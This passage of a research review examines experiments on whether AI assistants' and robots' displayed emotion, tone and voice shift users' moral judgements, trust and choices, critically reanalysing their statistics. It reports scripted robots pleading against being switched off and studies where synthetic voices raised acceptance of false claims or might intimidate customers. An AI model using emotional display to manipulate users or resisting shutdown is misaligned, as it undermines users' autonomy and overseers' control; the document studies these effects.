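*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue for the opposite of the participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

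Participants' beliefs about AI explained this. In pilot studies they rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said it had a fixed position or could not hold a real opinion. They saw little point in arguing with something that would not change its mind, so they did not rehearse their own arguments.

This finding concerns the content of the conversation and doesn't directly predict the effect of tone. It suggests that users will be less resistant to whatever they take the assistant's position to be. A user who already thinks it wrong to sell a present might dispute "That is permissible" with a friend but let it pass from an assistant. If the same user took the disapproval in the assistant's voice to be the real message, they would leave that unchallenged too. But the belief that AI has no opinions, which may strengthen the effect of an assistant's words, should also make people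 less inclined to hear an opinion in its tone of voice, and so may weaken the effect of its voice.

### Intuition, reasoning and tone

In his 2001 article *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that most moral judgements begin as quick, emotionally charged intuitions, and that people usually come up with reasons afterwards. In his model, people also influence one another by triggering new intuitions, and learning what a friend thinks can do this without any argument. If he is right, a disapproving voice could readily change a user's judgement. The user would feel at once that selling the present is a bit shabby and then find a reason, such as the friend's feelings, without mentioning the voice.

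Rationalists in the tradition of Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied how children's moral reasoning develops, give reasoning a larger role in moral judgement than Jonathan Haidt does. David Pizarro and Paul Bloom replied to Haidt in 2003 that intuitions themselves reflect earlier reasoning, and that people can change them by choosing what to attend to and how to interpret it. On this view, a user who has thought about gifts and ownership should be fairly resistant to an assistant's tone of voice, and more so if the assistant explains its answer.

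Landy and Goodwin's result concerns disgust from an unrelated source, while Haidt's claim is mainly about feelings that the act itself provokes. The result therefore supports the rationalists less than it might seem to. A voice reacting to the act is an intermediate case, because the emotion it expresses is about the act but comes from someone other than the person judging.

A rationalist could also expect tone to have an effect, because a sensible adviser sounding unhappy about a plan is a reason to look at the plan again. Van Kleef and colleagues found stronger effects of displayed emotion in people who were processing information more thoroughly, whereas theories that treat emotion as a shortcut for inattentive listeners predict the opposite. An effect of tone on careful listeners would therefore not settle the argument in Haidt's favour. Telling users that a computer had picked the voice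 at random would be a more revealing test. Users who had treated the tone as evidence should then disregard it, but an intuitive reaction might persist.

### Where the predictions diverge

Inference and contagion both predict that a disapproving "That is permissible" will lower acceptance compared with a neutral one, so that comparison can't distinguish them. Changing the set-up can distinguish them, and the table shows what each route predicts.

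| Change to the example | Emotion as evidence | Mood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user learns that the voice was random | The effect disappears | The effect may remain, unless the user also notices the mood | The effect fades |
| The user next considers an unrelated act | No effect on that judgement | Acceptance of that act falls too | No effect unless the assistant comments on it |
| The disapproval becomes louder and firmer | Acceptance falls further | Little change, or a further fall | Acceptance rises |

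The table has no column for users arguing back less, because that does not depend on the voice. A researcher could test it by telling some users that a person was speaking and counting their objections.

The last row matters most for experimenters. If a firm, disapproving voice lowers acceptance by 0.2 standard deviations through inference and raises it by 0.2 through confidence, the average effect is zero. A researcher could conclude that tone doesn't matter even though it affected listeners in two opposite ways.

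### When a display should fail or backfire

Emotional displays that seem fake should have less influence. Van Kleef and Côté report that people see those who smile authentically as more trustworthy and cooperative than those whose smiles are fake. But Van Zant and Berger found that speakers' persuasive delivery made them seem more sincere (*d* = 0.43). This may be partly because people regard tone of voice as spontaneous and hard to control. They have less reason to think so of an AI assistant, because its developer can specify a cheerful tone with one line of text.

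EASI also predicts that when people find an emotional display inappropriate, they respond more to how it makes them feel than to what it might mean. A chirpy answer to a question about a dying parent would probably make the user annoyed with the assistant without changing their view of the question. Entrepreneurs who show passion when pitching tend to receive better funding offers, but in competitive settings the passion seems threatening and reduces their support. In the disapproving "permissible", the voice doesn't match the words. Some users will look for a meaning in the mismatch, and others will blame faulty speech software.

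**Psychological reactance** is the urge to resist when someone seems to be threatening one's freedom to choose. When Van Zant and Berger's speakers said they wanted to convince the listener to buy the television, listeners liked it less (*d* = 0.32). In the choice experiment, listeners who found a speaker pushy were less likely to pick the recommended task. A user who hears the assistant's tone as scolding might sell the present partly in defiance. Researchers have looked for the same reaction in people advised by robots.

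The remaining condition is the belief that a machine has no feelings to report. It was unclear whether players thought a person was behind Ethan's name and face. So in *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions* (2013), de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale told some players that their opponent was a computer program and others that it was another participant. All of them played the same program. Players told they faced a person cooperated 73 per cent of the time when the face showed joy at cooperation and 55 per cent when it showed joy at exploitation. For players told they faced a computer, the figures were 64 and 54 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

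The researchers concluded that emotional displays have more effect when people think a human is behind them, but the evidence for a difference is weak. They analysed 84 people and tested the effect separately in each group. The gap was 8 percentage points wider with a supposed human, but their figures imply a standard error of about 12 points on that comparison, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Similarly, in a negotiation experiment in the same paper, people conceded more to an angry face, but the effect was significant only when they thought the face belonged to a person. But a later study, *Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing* (de Melo, Khooshabeh and colleagues, 2018), found that when the emotion signalled an intention to compete, people cooperated just as little with supposed humans as with computers.

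A user can also be certain that an assistant feels nothing and still take its tone seriously, because they assume its developers trained it to sound disapproving of questionable acts. If they learned that the tone came from a general style setting, they would have good reason to ignore it.

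## Experiments on displayed emotion and moral judgement

Only one published experiment seems to have kept an AI assistant's words the same, changed the emotion it displayed and measured the effect on people's moral judgements. Zhang and colleagues ran it online in 2024, using the animated chat balloons described earlier. Most other studies of machines that give moral advice or plead for themselves changed the words, so they are better evidence about persuasion in general than about tone.

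### The angry chat balloon

Participants considered two stories. In one, guerrillas threaten to behead a kidnapped journalist unless the government pays a million dollars, which the guerrillas will spend on weapons that kill many people. In the other, an armed group threatens to kill passengers on a bus unless the leader of an aid team hands over an employee. Each story had two versions, with a different question in each. In one version of the journalist story, participants judged whether it was acceptable to pay the ransom, and in the other, whether it was acceptable to veto a payment that Congress had approved.

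For each dilemma, participants wrote a comment, chose "acceptable" or "not acceptable" and rated their certainty. The assistant then argued against their choice in 30 to 35 words, and they chose and rated their certainty again. Zhang and colleagues made it disagree every time because earlier research suggests that a devil's advocate gets people to think harder. The language model GPT-4o wrote the replies, which were meant to be free of emotion and were the same for everyone who made a given choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the replies in a plain balloon, one that moved angrily or one that moved sadly. Of the 180 people recruited, 147 finished.

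The main outcome was a reversal score:

RCS = (−1)^*n* × (*x*₂ − *x*₁)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the ratings before and after the assistant's reply, on a scale from −3 to 3, and *n* is 0 if the first choice was "acceptable" and 1 if it was "not acceptable". The paper's worked example implies that −3 means complete certainty that the act is acceptable and 3 means complete certainty that it isn't. Someone who chose "acceptable" and went from −3 to −1 would score 2. Someone who chose "not acceptable" and went from 3 to 1 would also score 2, because the formula flips the sign when *n* is 1. A positive score means the person moved towards the opposite view, and a negative score means they became more set in their own.

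The table gives the average reversal scores and participants' ratings (also from −3 to 3) of how much anger and sadness the assistant conveyed.

| Balloon | Reversal score | Anger conveyed | Sadness conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.343 | −1.11 | 0.57 |
| Angry | 0.811 | 0.34 | 1.05 |
| Sad | 0.453 | −0.89 | 1.69 |

The type of balloon had a statistically significant effect on the reversal score, F(2, 132) = 4.155. People who saw the angry balloon moved further from their first answer than those who saw the plain or sad one. The sad and plain balloons did not differ measurably in their effect.

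Only 9 to 18 per cent of people changed their choice, depending on the dilemma. Zhang and colleagues don't break these figures down by balloon, so it is unclear whether anger led more people to change their choice or only made more people doubt it.

The score also has no fixed moral direction. Anger pushed participants who had approved the ransom towards disapproval, and those who had rejected it towards approval. The experiment therefore suggests that anger made the assistant more persuasive whichever side it argued, but doesn't show that an angry assistant makes people stricter.

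The balloons had no measurable effect on how much people trusted the assistant, how close they felt to it, or how capable of sympathy they thought it was. A company that checked only whether users trusted its assistant would have missed the change in their moral ratings.

Participants' sense of being influenced did not match the measured influence. The final survey asked how far the assistant had broadened their moral thinking, for example by reminding them how a decision might affect others. Men gave the angry assistant an average of 2.02 on a scale from −3 to 3, and the sad one 0.59. Women gave the sad assistant 1.90, but the angry one only 0.99, about the same as the plain one. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that anger shifted the certainty of both sexes alike, so it may have influenced women more than they realised. This is weak evidence of unnoticed influence, because each average comes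 from about two dozen people and the questions concerned broader thinking, not certainty. A person could know that an angry reply had shaken their confidence and still deny that it had helped them consider other people's feelings.

### How much weight the result can bear

Partial eta squared measures how much of the variation in scores a factor accounts for, once the other factors in the analysis have taken their share. It can be worked out from the reported F:

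η²ₚ = (2 × 4.155) / (2 × 4.155 + 132) ≈ 0.06

So the balloon accounted for about 6 per cent of the remaining variation, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect.

The paper lists "SD" values of 0.123, 0.123 and 0.113 beside the three averages. These are almost certainly standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of an average rather than the spread of people's scores. Standard errors of this size give an F of about 4.2, almost exactly the reported value, whereas standard deviations of this size would give an F close to 200 and the angry and plain groups would barely overlap. With roughly 47 people in each group, the standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.82. The difference between the angry and plain balloons is 0.47 points (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.14 to 0.80), which is then a *d* of about 0.57.

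That *d* is at least twice as large as the effects that Van Zant and Berger found for persuasive voices. Part of the gap arises because each person's score is an average over four dilemmas, and averaging reduces noise. If a person's four scores correlated at 0.2 (an assumed figure), the *d* for a single dilemma would be about 0.36. Chance may explain some of the rest, because small experiments that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate the effect. The paper reports a p-value of 0.171 for the difference between the sad and plain balloons, but its own averages and errors imply about 0.5. Its list of the assistant's replies also repeats the ransom text under the story about the bus. This is probably a slip in preparing the paper, but if participants saw those replies, half of their judgements followed an argument about a different case.

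A more serious problem is that the analysis adjusted for participants' emotional state, which the researchers measured in the final survey, after the balloons had appeared. If an angry balloon works partly by upsetting people, adjusting for how upset they are removes part of its effect. The experiment therefore can't rule out emotional contagion, and it may understate the total effect of the display.

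It is also unclear whether anger was responsible. The angry group rated the assistant as more sad (1.05) than angry (0.34, just above the middle of the scale). Even the plain balloon seemed slightly sad, which is not surprising because its text, though meant to be emotionless, included the phrase "brutally behead the journalist". The researchers excluded five people who read the wrong emotion from their balloon.

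The plain balloon stayed still, so movement alone could have drawn attention to the argument, regardless of emotion. The sad balloon partly controls for this, because it also moved and had much less effect, but angry movement is probably more vigorous than sad movement. Testing the surprised balloon from the same set would have helped to separate the effect of emotion from that of vigorous movement.

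Two features of the design limit how far the result applies to real assistants. The researchers chose the emotions, whereas in a product a model or a general style setting would often choose them. The emotions also suited the words. Anger at a murderer and sadness for a victim both fit a reply about a beheading, so no participant saw a display that contradicted the stated answer.

The experiment supports the third of the five premises, that displays change users' moral acceptance, but only in a narrow form. An emotional display can add to the force of an argument that it agrees with, at least for a few minutes. The experiment provides no evidence that a display can sway people when it conflicts with the words or when no argument comes with it. It also supports the weak reading of the second premise, that a researcher can vary the display alone. Zhang and colleagues see uses for an angry assistant,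 such as challenging rigid thinking in negotiation training, but warn that companies could use one to intimidate customers into accepting bad terms. The experiment has no bearing on the fourth premise, which concerns whether such uses would be objectionable.

### Warm and formal advisers

A larger experiment, by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao, compared a warm chatbot with a formal one. The results appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*, and *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes them for general readers. The 447 participants, recruited through a Chinese survey platform, began with a twenty-turn conversation about personal stress. The warm chatbot was supportive and used emojis, while the formal one concentrated on logic and efficiency. Some participants then read a life-and-death moral dilemma, and others read a less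 serious one. The chatbot either accepted harm to one person to prevent more harm, or refused to cause any harm.

People's judgements depended less on the chatbot's style alone than on whether that style suited the situation. When the stakes were low, people tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotion. They credited the formal chatbot with more moral agency and emotional capacity when lives were at stake, particularly if it recommended the trade-off.

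This experiment varied wording and emojis, not displayed emotion. It also reports how participants judged the chatbot rather than the act, so it doesn't show whether warmth made anyone more willing to accept a harm. Ratings of an adviser can be a poor guide to its influence, as the results for the angry balloon suggest.

Arlinghaus, Straßmann and Dix, in *A Robot's Moral Advice Is Not Appreciated*, came closer to measuring influence. They showed each of 317 people in Germany a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, giving advice on one of three hospital decisions: which scanner to buy, which ventilators to buy on a fixed budget, or which of three patients should get an intensive-care bed. Pepper spoke either in a "social" style, with personal remarks and phrases using "we", or in a "functional" one, with rational arguments in the third person. The researchers varied only the wording because earlier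 studies had mixed it with gestures, gaze and eye colour.

The style had no measurable effect on how confident people were in their decision, how helpful they found the advice or how much they said they relied on it. The type of decision had a large effect. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated Pepper's help 39 points lower for the intensive-care bed than for the scanner, and their reliance on it 43 points lower. Arlinghaus and colleagues interpret this as **algorithm aversion**, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of a person's, which seems to be stronger for moral decisions.

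The aversion may have hidden an effect of style. If people have already decided that a robot should not choose who gets a bed, a friendlier manner can do little to change how much they rely on it. People also rated their own reliance and may have underestimated it. The three decisions differed in more than their moral content, since a buyer can calculate which scanner pays for itself soonest, but no calculation can settle which patient deserves the bed. The title of a longer paper on the same experiment, *Increased morality through social communication or decision situation* (Arlinghaus, Straßmann and Dix, 2025), attributes worse acceptance of robot advisers to both the situation and the social communication.

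Pepper's failure to persuade does not settle whether displayed emotion can persuade people. Arlinghaus and colleagues suggest that a robot's words may need to come with non-verbal signals to have an effect. A version of the experiment that kept the robot's words the same and varied its voice or posture would test this.

### Robots that protest or plead

Robots that object to an order have sometimes produced large effects, but the experiments usually compared an objection with silence. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, gave 85 people the chance to switch off a robot they had just interacted with. People were more inclined to leave it on if it objected. The robot had earlier behaved in either a humanlike or a machinelike way, and people hesitated longest when a machinelike robot objected. The study didn't compare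 the same objection in different tones, so the result can't be attributed to tone.

In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz tried to separate the effect of a robot's voice from the effect of its words. Each participant met Nao, a small humanoid robot, which finished building a tower of red cans and showed pride in it. The participant then gave Nao spoken orders to knock down at least one of three towers, with the understanding that knocking down more was better. If told to destroy the red tower, Nao protested, "But I just built the red tower." After a second order, it said, "Please, I worked really hard on it." After a third, it said "Please, no", knelt, put its head in its hands and sobbed. In an earlier experiment with this set-up, about half of the participants spared the tower when the robot protested, and none did when it obeyed silently.

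In the new experiment, half of the 42 participants heard the robot's protests, and the other half read them on a laptop screen, with a crying-face emoticon instead of sobs. The robot knelt and lowered its head in both versions. Thirteen of the 21 participants who heard the protests and ten of the 21 who read them knocked the red tower down, but the difference was not significant.

A voice therefore wasn't necessary for the protest to work, but the experiment was too small to show that a voice makes no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of a voice runs from about 15 percentage points fewer towers destroyed to about 44 points more. The paper suggests that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, even though its counts show that more people destroyed the tower when the robot spoke. The experiment also assigned people to the two versions by day instead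 of individually at random.

Participants' explanations differed more between the spoken and written versions than their behaviour did. Six people in the spoken version explained why they had spared a tower, and four of them mentioned the robot's emotional display. In the written version, ten of eleven mentioned its reluctance, and only one mentioned the crying posture. The sobbing may have given people a different reason for the same choice, or it may just have been what they remembered when asked.

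This is the closest the protest studies come to varying tone, but it compares speech with writing rather than different emotional deliveries. A related experiment, *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014), also found little difference between people's reactions to protests from humanoid and non-humanoid robots.

Sparing a tower may not be a moral judgement. Some participants may have thought it wrong to distress the robot, while others may have felt awkward or assumed the robot was malfunctioning. The robot was also pleading about its own work, whereas an assistant asked about reading a partner's messages has nothing at stake. Even if people give in to a victim's tears, they might ignore an adviser's concerned voice.

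### How far chatbot text moves moral judgement

Experiments with text give an idea of how much an AI system can shift moral judgements over a whole conversation. In Teng and colleagues' study of 53 people, the chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an immoral act above the midpoint of a nine-point scale, and for strictness if they had rated it below. Among the 47 people who returned after about two weeks, ratings of the acts the chatbot had tried to excuse fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation, and were 6.81 when they returned. Ratings of the acts it had argued should be judged more strictly rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and were 4.67 two weeks later, though this comparison involved only 26 people. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot barely changed.

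Teng and colleagues report effect sizes from 0.7 to 1.6 immediately after the conversations, and larger ones later. These figures probably exaggerate the change. Sorting the acts by whether people rated them high or low narrows the spread of the starting scores, and dividing by a smaller spread makes the same shift look bigger. High ratings also tend to drift down on a second measurement, and low ones up, even without persuasion. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this drift because their average mixes high and low ratings, although Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled it out. On the rating scale, the shifts were between about half a point and one and a half points.

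In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a stronger design and found lasting effects. They built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from consequences. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 dilemmas with one or the other. They then estimated separately how strongly each person favoured rules and good outcomes, since a person can care a lot about both.

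Immediately after the conversations, the group with the rule-based chatbot leaned further towards rules than the other group (*d* = 0.90), and the group with the outcome-based chatbot leaned further towards outcomes (*d* = 0.98). Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Each chatbot had strengthened the kind of reasoning it used and left the other kind roughly unchanged. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the principles. That is plausible, but the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered their earlier answers.

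*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT advised people against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice influenced them whether or not it came with a reason. By contrast, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons increased the AI's influence. Their participants heard a supposed AI give its verdict on a series of dilemmas before they gave their own. They conformed more when it added a sentence or two of justification (*d* = 0.80), which brought conformity close to the level produced by a unanimous group of people.

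The two results may differ because Venerina and colleagues chose verdicts that went against what most people in a control group thought, and an unpopular verdict probably needs more defending. But if people sometimes follow a verdict given without an argument, they must be relying on something else, and the assistant's tone is one of the few other things available to them.

The effect in the balloon experiment looks surprisingly large beside these. The difference of 0.47 between anger and plain is about 8 per cent of the full range of its scale, and the immediate shifts that Teng and colleagues found are 6 to 16 per cent of theirs. An animated balloon is a much slighter intervention than a conversation tailored to change someone's mind, so the comparison, though rough, is another reason to suspect that 0.47 is an overestimate.

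Nobody knows how long the effect of a display lasts, because Zhang and colleagues measured it only in the minutes after the reply. It may fade sooner than the effect of text, since people can recall an argument weeks later, but a tone of voice gives them no reasons to remember. It could also last indirectly, if the tone led someone to change their answer and they later stood by the new one without recalling why they gave it.

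### When a model chooses the display

No experiment on moral judgement appears to have let a model choose which emotion to display, or to have made the displayed emotion conflict with the stated answer. These cases matter most for the claim that displayed emotion is a separate channel.

The technology for the first kind of experiment exists. In *Real-time emotion generation in human-robot dialogue using large language models*, Mishra, Verdonschot and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to predict, during a conversation, which emotion a robot should show next. The robot made the matching face, and 47 people tried it. In *Xpress* (2025), a language model wrote the code for a storytelling robot's expressions, producing 245 different faces over 12 stories. *Emo-H2A* (2026) introduced a method for driving a robot's face directly from a language model's internal activity, one word fragment at a time.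 These researchers mainly aim to make expressions fit the conversation, so any effect on moral acceptance would be a side effect.

A display can show the right emotion at the wrong intensity, as some people who watched the robot in *Xpress* thought it did. This is a minor flaw in a story, but in moral advice, mild concern could mean "think about it" while alarm could mean "don't do it", and the user would have only the face to judge by.

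Venerina and colleagues played their AI's verdicts as recorded messages in a synthetic, robotic voice, which makes theirs one of the few moral-advice experiments in which the machine spoke. They kept the voice the same throughout because they were interested in the verdicts and the reasons. Recording each verdict again in an approving and a disapproving voice would take little new equipment and would show whether people follow the words or the tone when the two conflict.

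## Experiments with robots, virtual faces and synthetic voices outside moral questions

Researchers have tested machines' faces and voices far more often on shopping, teamwork, donations and politics than on moral questions. Some of these experiments varied the display in ways that the moral ones have not, for instance by pairing a smiling face with an unsmiling voice. Their outcomes are a weaker guide to moral influence, because an enthusiastic-sounding robot can persuade someone to buy a blender without changing what they think is acceptable.

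### Smiles in the face and the voice

Torre, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) set up a survival game in a Dublin science museum for *The Effect of Audio-Visual Smiles on Social Influence*. Visitors imagined that they had crash-landed on the moon, 200 miles from their mother ship, and ranked six objects, including a rope, a tank of milk and a life raft, by how much they would need them. A lifelike male character on a screen then proposed a different order, with a reason for each object, and the visitors ranked the objects again.

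The character's sentences came from a fixed script. An actor had recorded each one with and without a smile, and the researchers combined the recordings so that the character smiled in both face and voice, in neither, or in only one.

The character always reversed the order of the player's top five objects and left the sixth in place, which changed the order of ten pairs. The researchers counted how many pairs were still in the opposite order at the end, so a player who changed nothing scored 10 and one who accepted the whole proposal scored 0.

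Among the 597 people who both saw and heard the character, smiling made no overall difference to its influence. With roughly 150 people in each of the four groups, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of about *d* = 0.3 between any two groups. It would probably have missed an effect of 0.15 to 0.2, the size Van Zant and Berger found for some persuasive human voices. A large effect of smiling is therefore unlikely in this game, but a small one is still possible.

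Torre and colleagues then looked at individual objects. For the object that players had originally ranked first, the character with a smiling face and a neutral voice had more influence than the one with a smiling face and a smiling voice. Players also rated the mixed version as more trustworthy. The researchers looked at individual objects only after finding no overall effect, and they checked several positions in the ranking, so the result may be due to chance. It does not support the idea that a matching face and voice are always more persuasive.

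Two smaller versions used only the voice or only the face. With the voice alone (78 people), smiling again had no overall effect. With the face alone and the words in subtitles (101 people), players followed the advice more when the face was neutral than when it smiled. Based on the researchers' model, this effect seems to have depended on how good the player's first ranking was. For someone who disagreed with NASA's experts on seven of the fifteen pairs, the estimated final ranking was about 1.4 pairs further from the advice when the face smiled. This estimate is rough because the model also adjusts for players' opinions of the character, which the smile may have changed.

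A smile may have seemed out of place because only the player was in danger. In the main experiment, players who thought the character looked happier followed it less, which fits the EASI theory's prediction about inappropriate displays, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers left out people with only basic English.

In the same study, 98 people online also rated how pleasant and how excited the character seemed. When both face and voice were present, a smiling face made it seem much more pleasant, while a smiling voice made it seem more excited but not more pleasant. If the same holds for an assistant with an animated face, a warm voice may do little to offset a stern expression. But in an earlier experiment with a cruder animated face, people relied more on the voice, so the result probably depends on how expressive the face and voice are.

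### Robot faces and robot manners

A face can also affect whether people ask for advice at all. *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction* (Ghazali et al., 2018) reports an experiment in which 72 people made ten choices about a drink for an alien. At each step they could choose for themselves or pay slightly more to let a robot choose. The robot's animated face had either upturned eyebrows and lips, which people tend to trust in humans, or downturned ones, which they tend not to. In both versions the robot gave its advice bluntly, for example by telling players they were "obliged" to pick a certain design.

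People with the trustworthy-looking robot asked for help 5.31 times on average, against 4.25 times for the others (*d* of about 0.48), but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost no difference to about two extra requests. The effect on stated trust was larger, at 5.29 against 4.38 on a seven-point scale (*d* of about 0.94). The untrustworthy-looking robot also made people angrier, by about a point and a half on a five-point scale. Ghazali and colleagues counted this anger as part of psychological reactance.

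The robot's face did not react to anything, including the player's choices. Players may still have seen upturned lips as a slight smile and lowered brows as a scowl, but nobody asked them whether they did. They also rated the trustworthy face as more attractive, and a statistical analysis suggested that liking the robot accounted for its effects on trust and reactance, but not for the requests for help.

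How much people said they trusted the robot was barely related to how often they asked for its help (the correlation was 0.15, not statistically significant). Trust was similarly poor at predicting how much the angry chat balloon influenced people.

*A Systematic Review of Experimental Work on Persuasive Social Robots* (Liu, Tetteroo and Markopoulos, 2022) covered 60 studies from 54 papers. Robots that used more social cues, such as speech and gaze, were generally more persuasive, although gestures had only marginal effects. Results were mixed for a robot's character, including its friendliness, gender and apparent trustworthiness. One study found that a more humanlike robot provoked more reactance, so adding social cues can also make people resist.

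Many of these studies were too small to support firm conclusions. The reviewers found that more than half had fewer than 20 participants and only three had more than 100. A comparison of two groups of ten people can reliably detect only a very large effect, with a *d* of about 1.3. Most of the studies also consisted of a single laboratory session, when the robot was still a novelty.

Two of the studies used the term "social speech" for different things. One compared a speaking robot with a silent one, and the other compared emotional speech with emotionless speech, so only the second tested displayed emotion. Other experiments used emotional appeals as one persuasive strategy among several, alongside logic, authority and threats. These strategies were different verbal messages, so the results belong with the evidence on wording.

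Liu and colleagues also describe three attempts to reproduce peer pressure with groups of robots. The first found no significant effect. Of the other two, one made the robots move in unison and the other mixed human and robot peers, and both found a significant effect. Similarly, a study that finds no effect of a concerned voice could have used a voice that didn't sound concerned enough.

### Synthetic voices in shopping and question answering

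The most dramatic figures come from a small experiment by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), reported in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*. They played female synthetic voices to 36 Mandarin speakers, whose average age was 22.6. The participants shopped on a mock website and answered factual questions. The voices sounded authoritative, friendly, urgent, uncertain or "emotional", which meant a highly variable pitch intended to convey feelings such as joy and sympathy. The researchers compared a normal and an exaggerated version of each voice with a neutral one.

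In question answering, the target statements were false claims drawn from political, environmental and medical collections, so anyone who chose one had accepted misinformation. The table shows how responses changed between the neutral and altered voices.

| Voice | Chose the target statement | Trust in a statement, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | 22.7% to 77.3% | Not tested |
| Emotional | 27.2% to 81.8% | 4.97 to 5.20 |
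| Friendly | 34.8% to 55.9% | 4.91 to 4.42 |
| Urgent | Not tested | 4.78 to 3.85 |

The authoritative and emotional voices each raised selection of the target by 54.6 percentage points. But the emotional voice raised trust by only 0.23 points, and the friendly and urgent voices lowered it.

The gain of 0.23 may well be noise, because the three starting figures in the last column are all ratings of the neutral voice and still differ by up to 0.19. The drop of 0.93 for the urgent voice is harder to dismiss as noise, but listeners may have been reacting partly to recordings that sounded odd. The exaggerated urgent recordings were almost 10 decibels quieter than the normal urgent ones, although the design called for a louder voice.

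Choices may have moved more than trust because a small effect can decide between three statements that a listener finds about equally plausible, while barely changing a rating. The target may also have stood out from the other options. The researchers describe generating the "manipulated statements" in the altered voice, which suggests that the competing options stayed neutral. An assistant normally reads a whole list in one voice, so it would not single out an option this way unless somebody designed it to.

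### Why "+2027.6%" misleads

The paper's headline figure comes from the shopping task, where an exaggerated authoritative voice raised selection of the target product from 2.9 to 61.7 per cent. The increase is 58.8 percentage points. Dividing it by the starting figure gives

(61.7 − 2.9) / 2.9 ≈ 20.28,

or an increase of about 2,028 per cent. In question answering, the same type of voice produced an increase of 54.6 points, which the paper reports as +240.5%. The two effects are almost the same size in percentage points. The percentages differ more than eightfold because hardly anyone chose the target product when the neutral voice presented it.

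The starting figure of 2.9 per cent matches 1 choice out of 34. If one more person had chosen the target with the neutral voice, the starting figure would have been 5.9 per cent and the headline increase about 950 per cent. If nobody had chosen it, the percentage increase could not have been calculated. In either case, the absolute figures would have changed by only about three percentage points.

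The question-answering results are also based on small numbers. 22.7 and 77.3 per cent fit 5 and 17 choices out of 22. If those are the real counts, the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 10 to 43 per cent and from about 57 to 90 per cent. An effect is still likely, but its size is very uncertain.

Even a reliable effect of authority would not be an effect of emotion. The authoritative voice was slow, low and clearly articulated, which suggests expertise or status. A doctor can sound authoritative while pleased, annoyed or sad about test results. The effect would be closer to the one Van Zant and Berger studied, in which speakers persuade by sounding confident. But listeners find it hard to tell authority and emotion apart. After the experiment, participants recognised the authoritative voice only two-thirds of the time, and often mistook other tones for the emotional one.

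Each participant also heard several voices in quick succession. Comparing people with themselves is efficient, but it makes the differences between voices easier to notice. One participant wondered at first whether they had misheard, and by the second change was sure that there were several voices. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted. In ordinary use, people hear much the same voice every day, and the experiment can't show whether they would stop noticing its tone or come to rely on it.

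Zhang, Chen and colleagues also adjusted some of the text to suit each voice. They describe the changes as minimal, but a few friendlier words could add to the effect of a friendly tone. Van Zant and Berger's experiments, which held the words constant, found much smaller effects.

### Calls to customers and voters

Field experiments avoid some of these problems because people don't know that researchers are comparing voices. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls to customers. Gentle and stern tones were more persuasive than coquettish ones. The voice's apparent age had no overall effect, and its gender mattered only in combination with the emotional tone. No voice was best for everyone, and the results varied with the customer's gender, the product's price and whether the call came on a weekday or at the weekend.

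This is good evidence that tone can affect what customers do, but the experiments were large enough to detect small differences, so the effect could still be small. Suppose 5 per cent of customers accept an offer, and researchers compare two tones using 12,500 calls for each. They would have a good chance of detecting a difference of only 0.8 percentage points. A company making millions of calls would care about that difference, but an individual customer probably wouldn't notice it.

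Gentle and stern tones are nearly opposites, yet both did better than a coquettish tone, which suggests that warmth was not what mattered. The two better tones are normal in a business call, so customers may have been responding to whether the tone was appropriate.

*The Sound of Persuasion* describes an experiment on political persuasion in which 4,300 people had live telephone conversations with AI agents that tried to change their minds on an assigned topic. The agents all used the same prompt, but the researchers randomly gave them male-sounding or female-sounding voices. This made no overall difference to how persuasive the agents were.

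The experiment had about 2,150 people in each group, enough that it would usually have detected a *d* of 0.09. The results differed by topic, however. Female voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions at odds with gender stereotypes, but male voices were not.

This experiment varied gender, not displayed emotion. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* reports that people find voices similar to their own more persuasive, but that finding isn't about displayed emotion either. Still, the political experiment shows how the effect of a voice can depend on the message. For example, a concerned tone might strengthen a warning but weaken a reassurance.

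### A donation experiment without a voice

In the charity experiment from *The Bots of Persuasion*, the chatbots' personality had no direct effect on donations either. Each bot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants spent three minutes in written chat with a bot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity, then divided a virtual €10 between that charity and one they had named earlier as their favourite.

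People who talked to the pessimistic bots felt worse and found the bots less trustworthy and less competent, but tended to give more. People who trusted the bot or felt more empathy for the cause also gave more. Pessimism may therefore have reduced donations by lowering trust, while raising them through distress or some other reaction. The researchers see a risk that companies could use gloomy language to make people feel bad and then profit from their compliance. That concern is reasonable but not demonstrated, since the overall effect was not significant.

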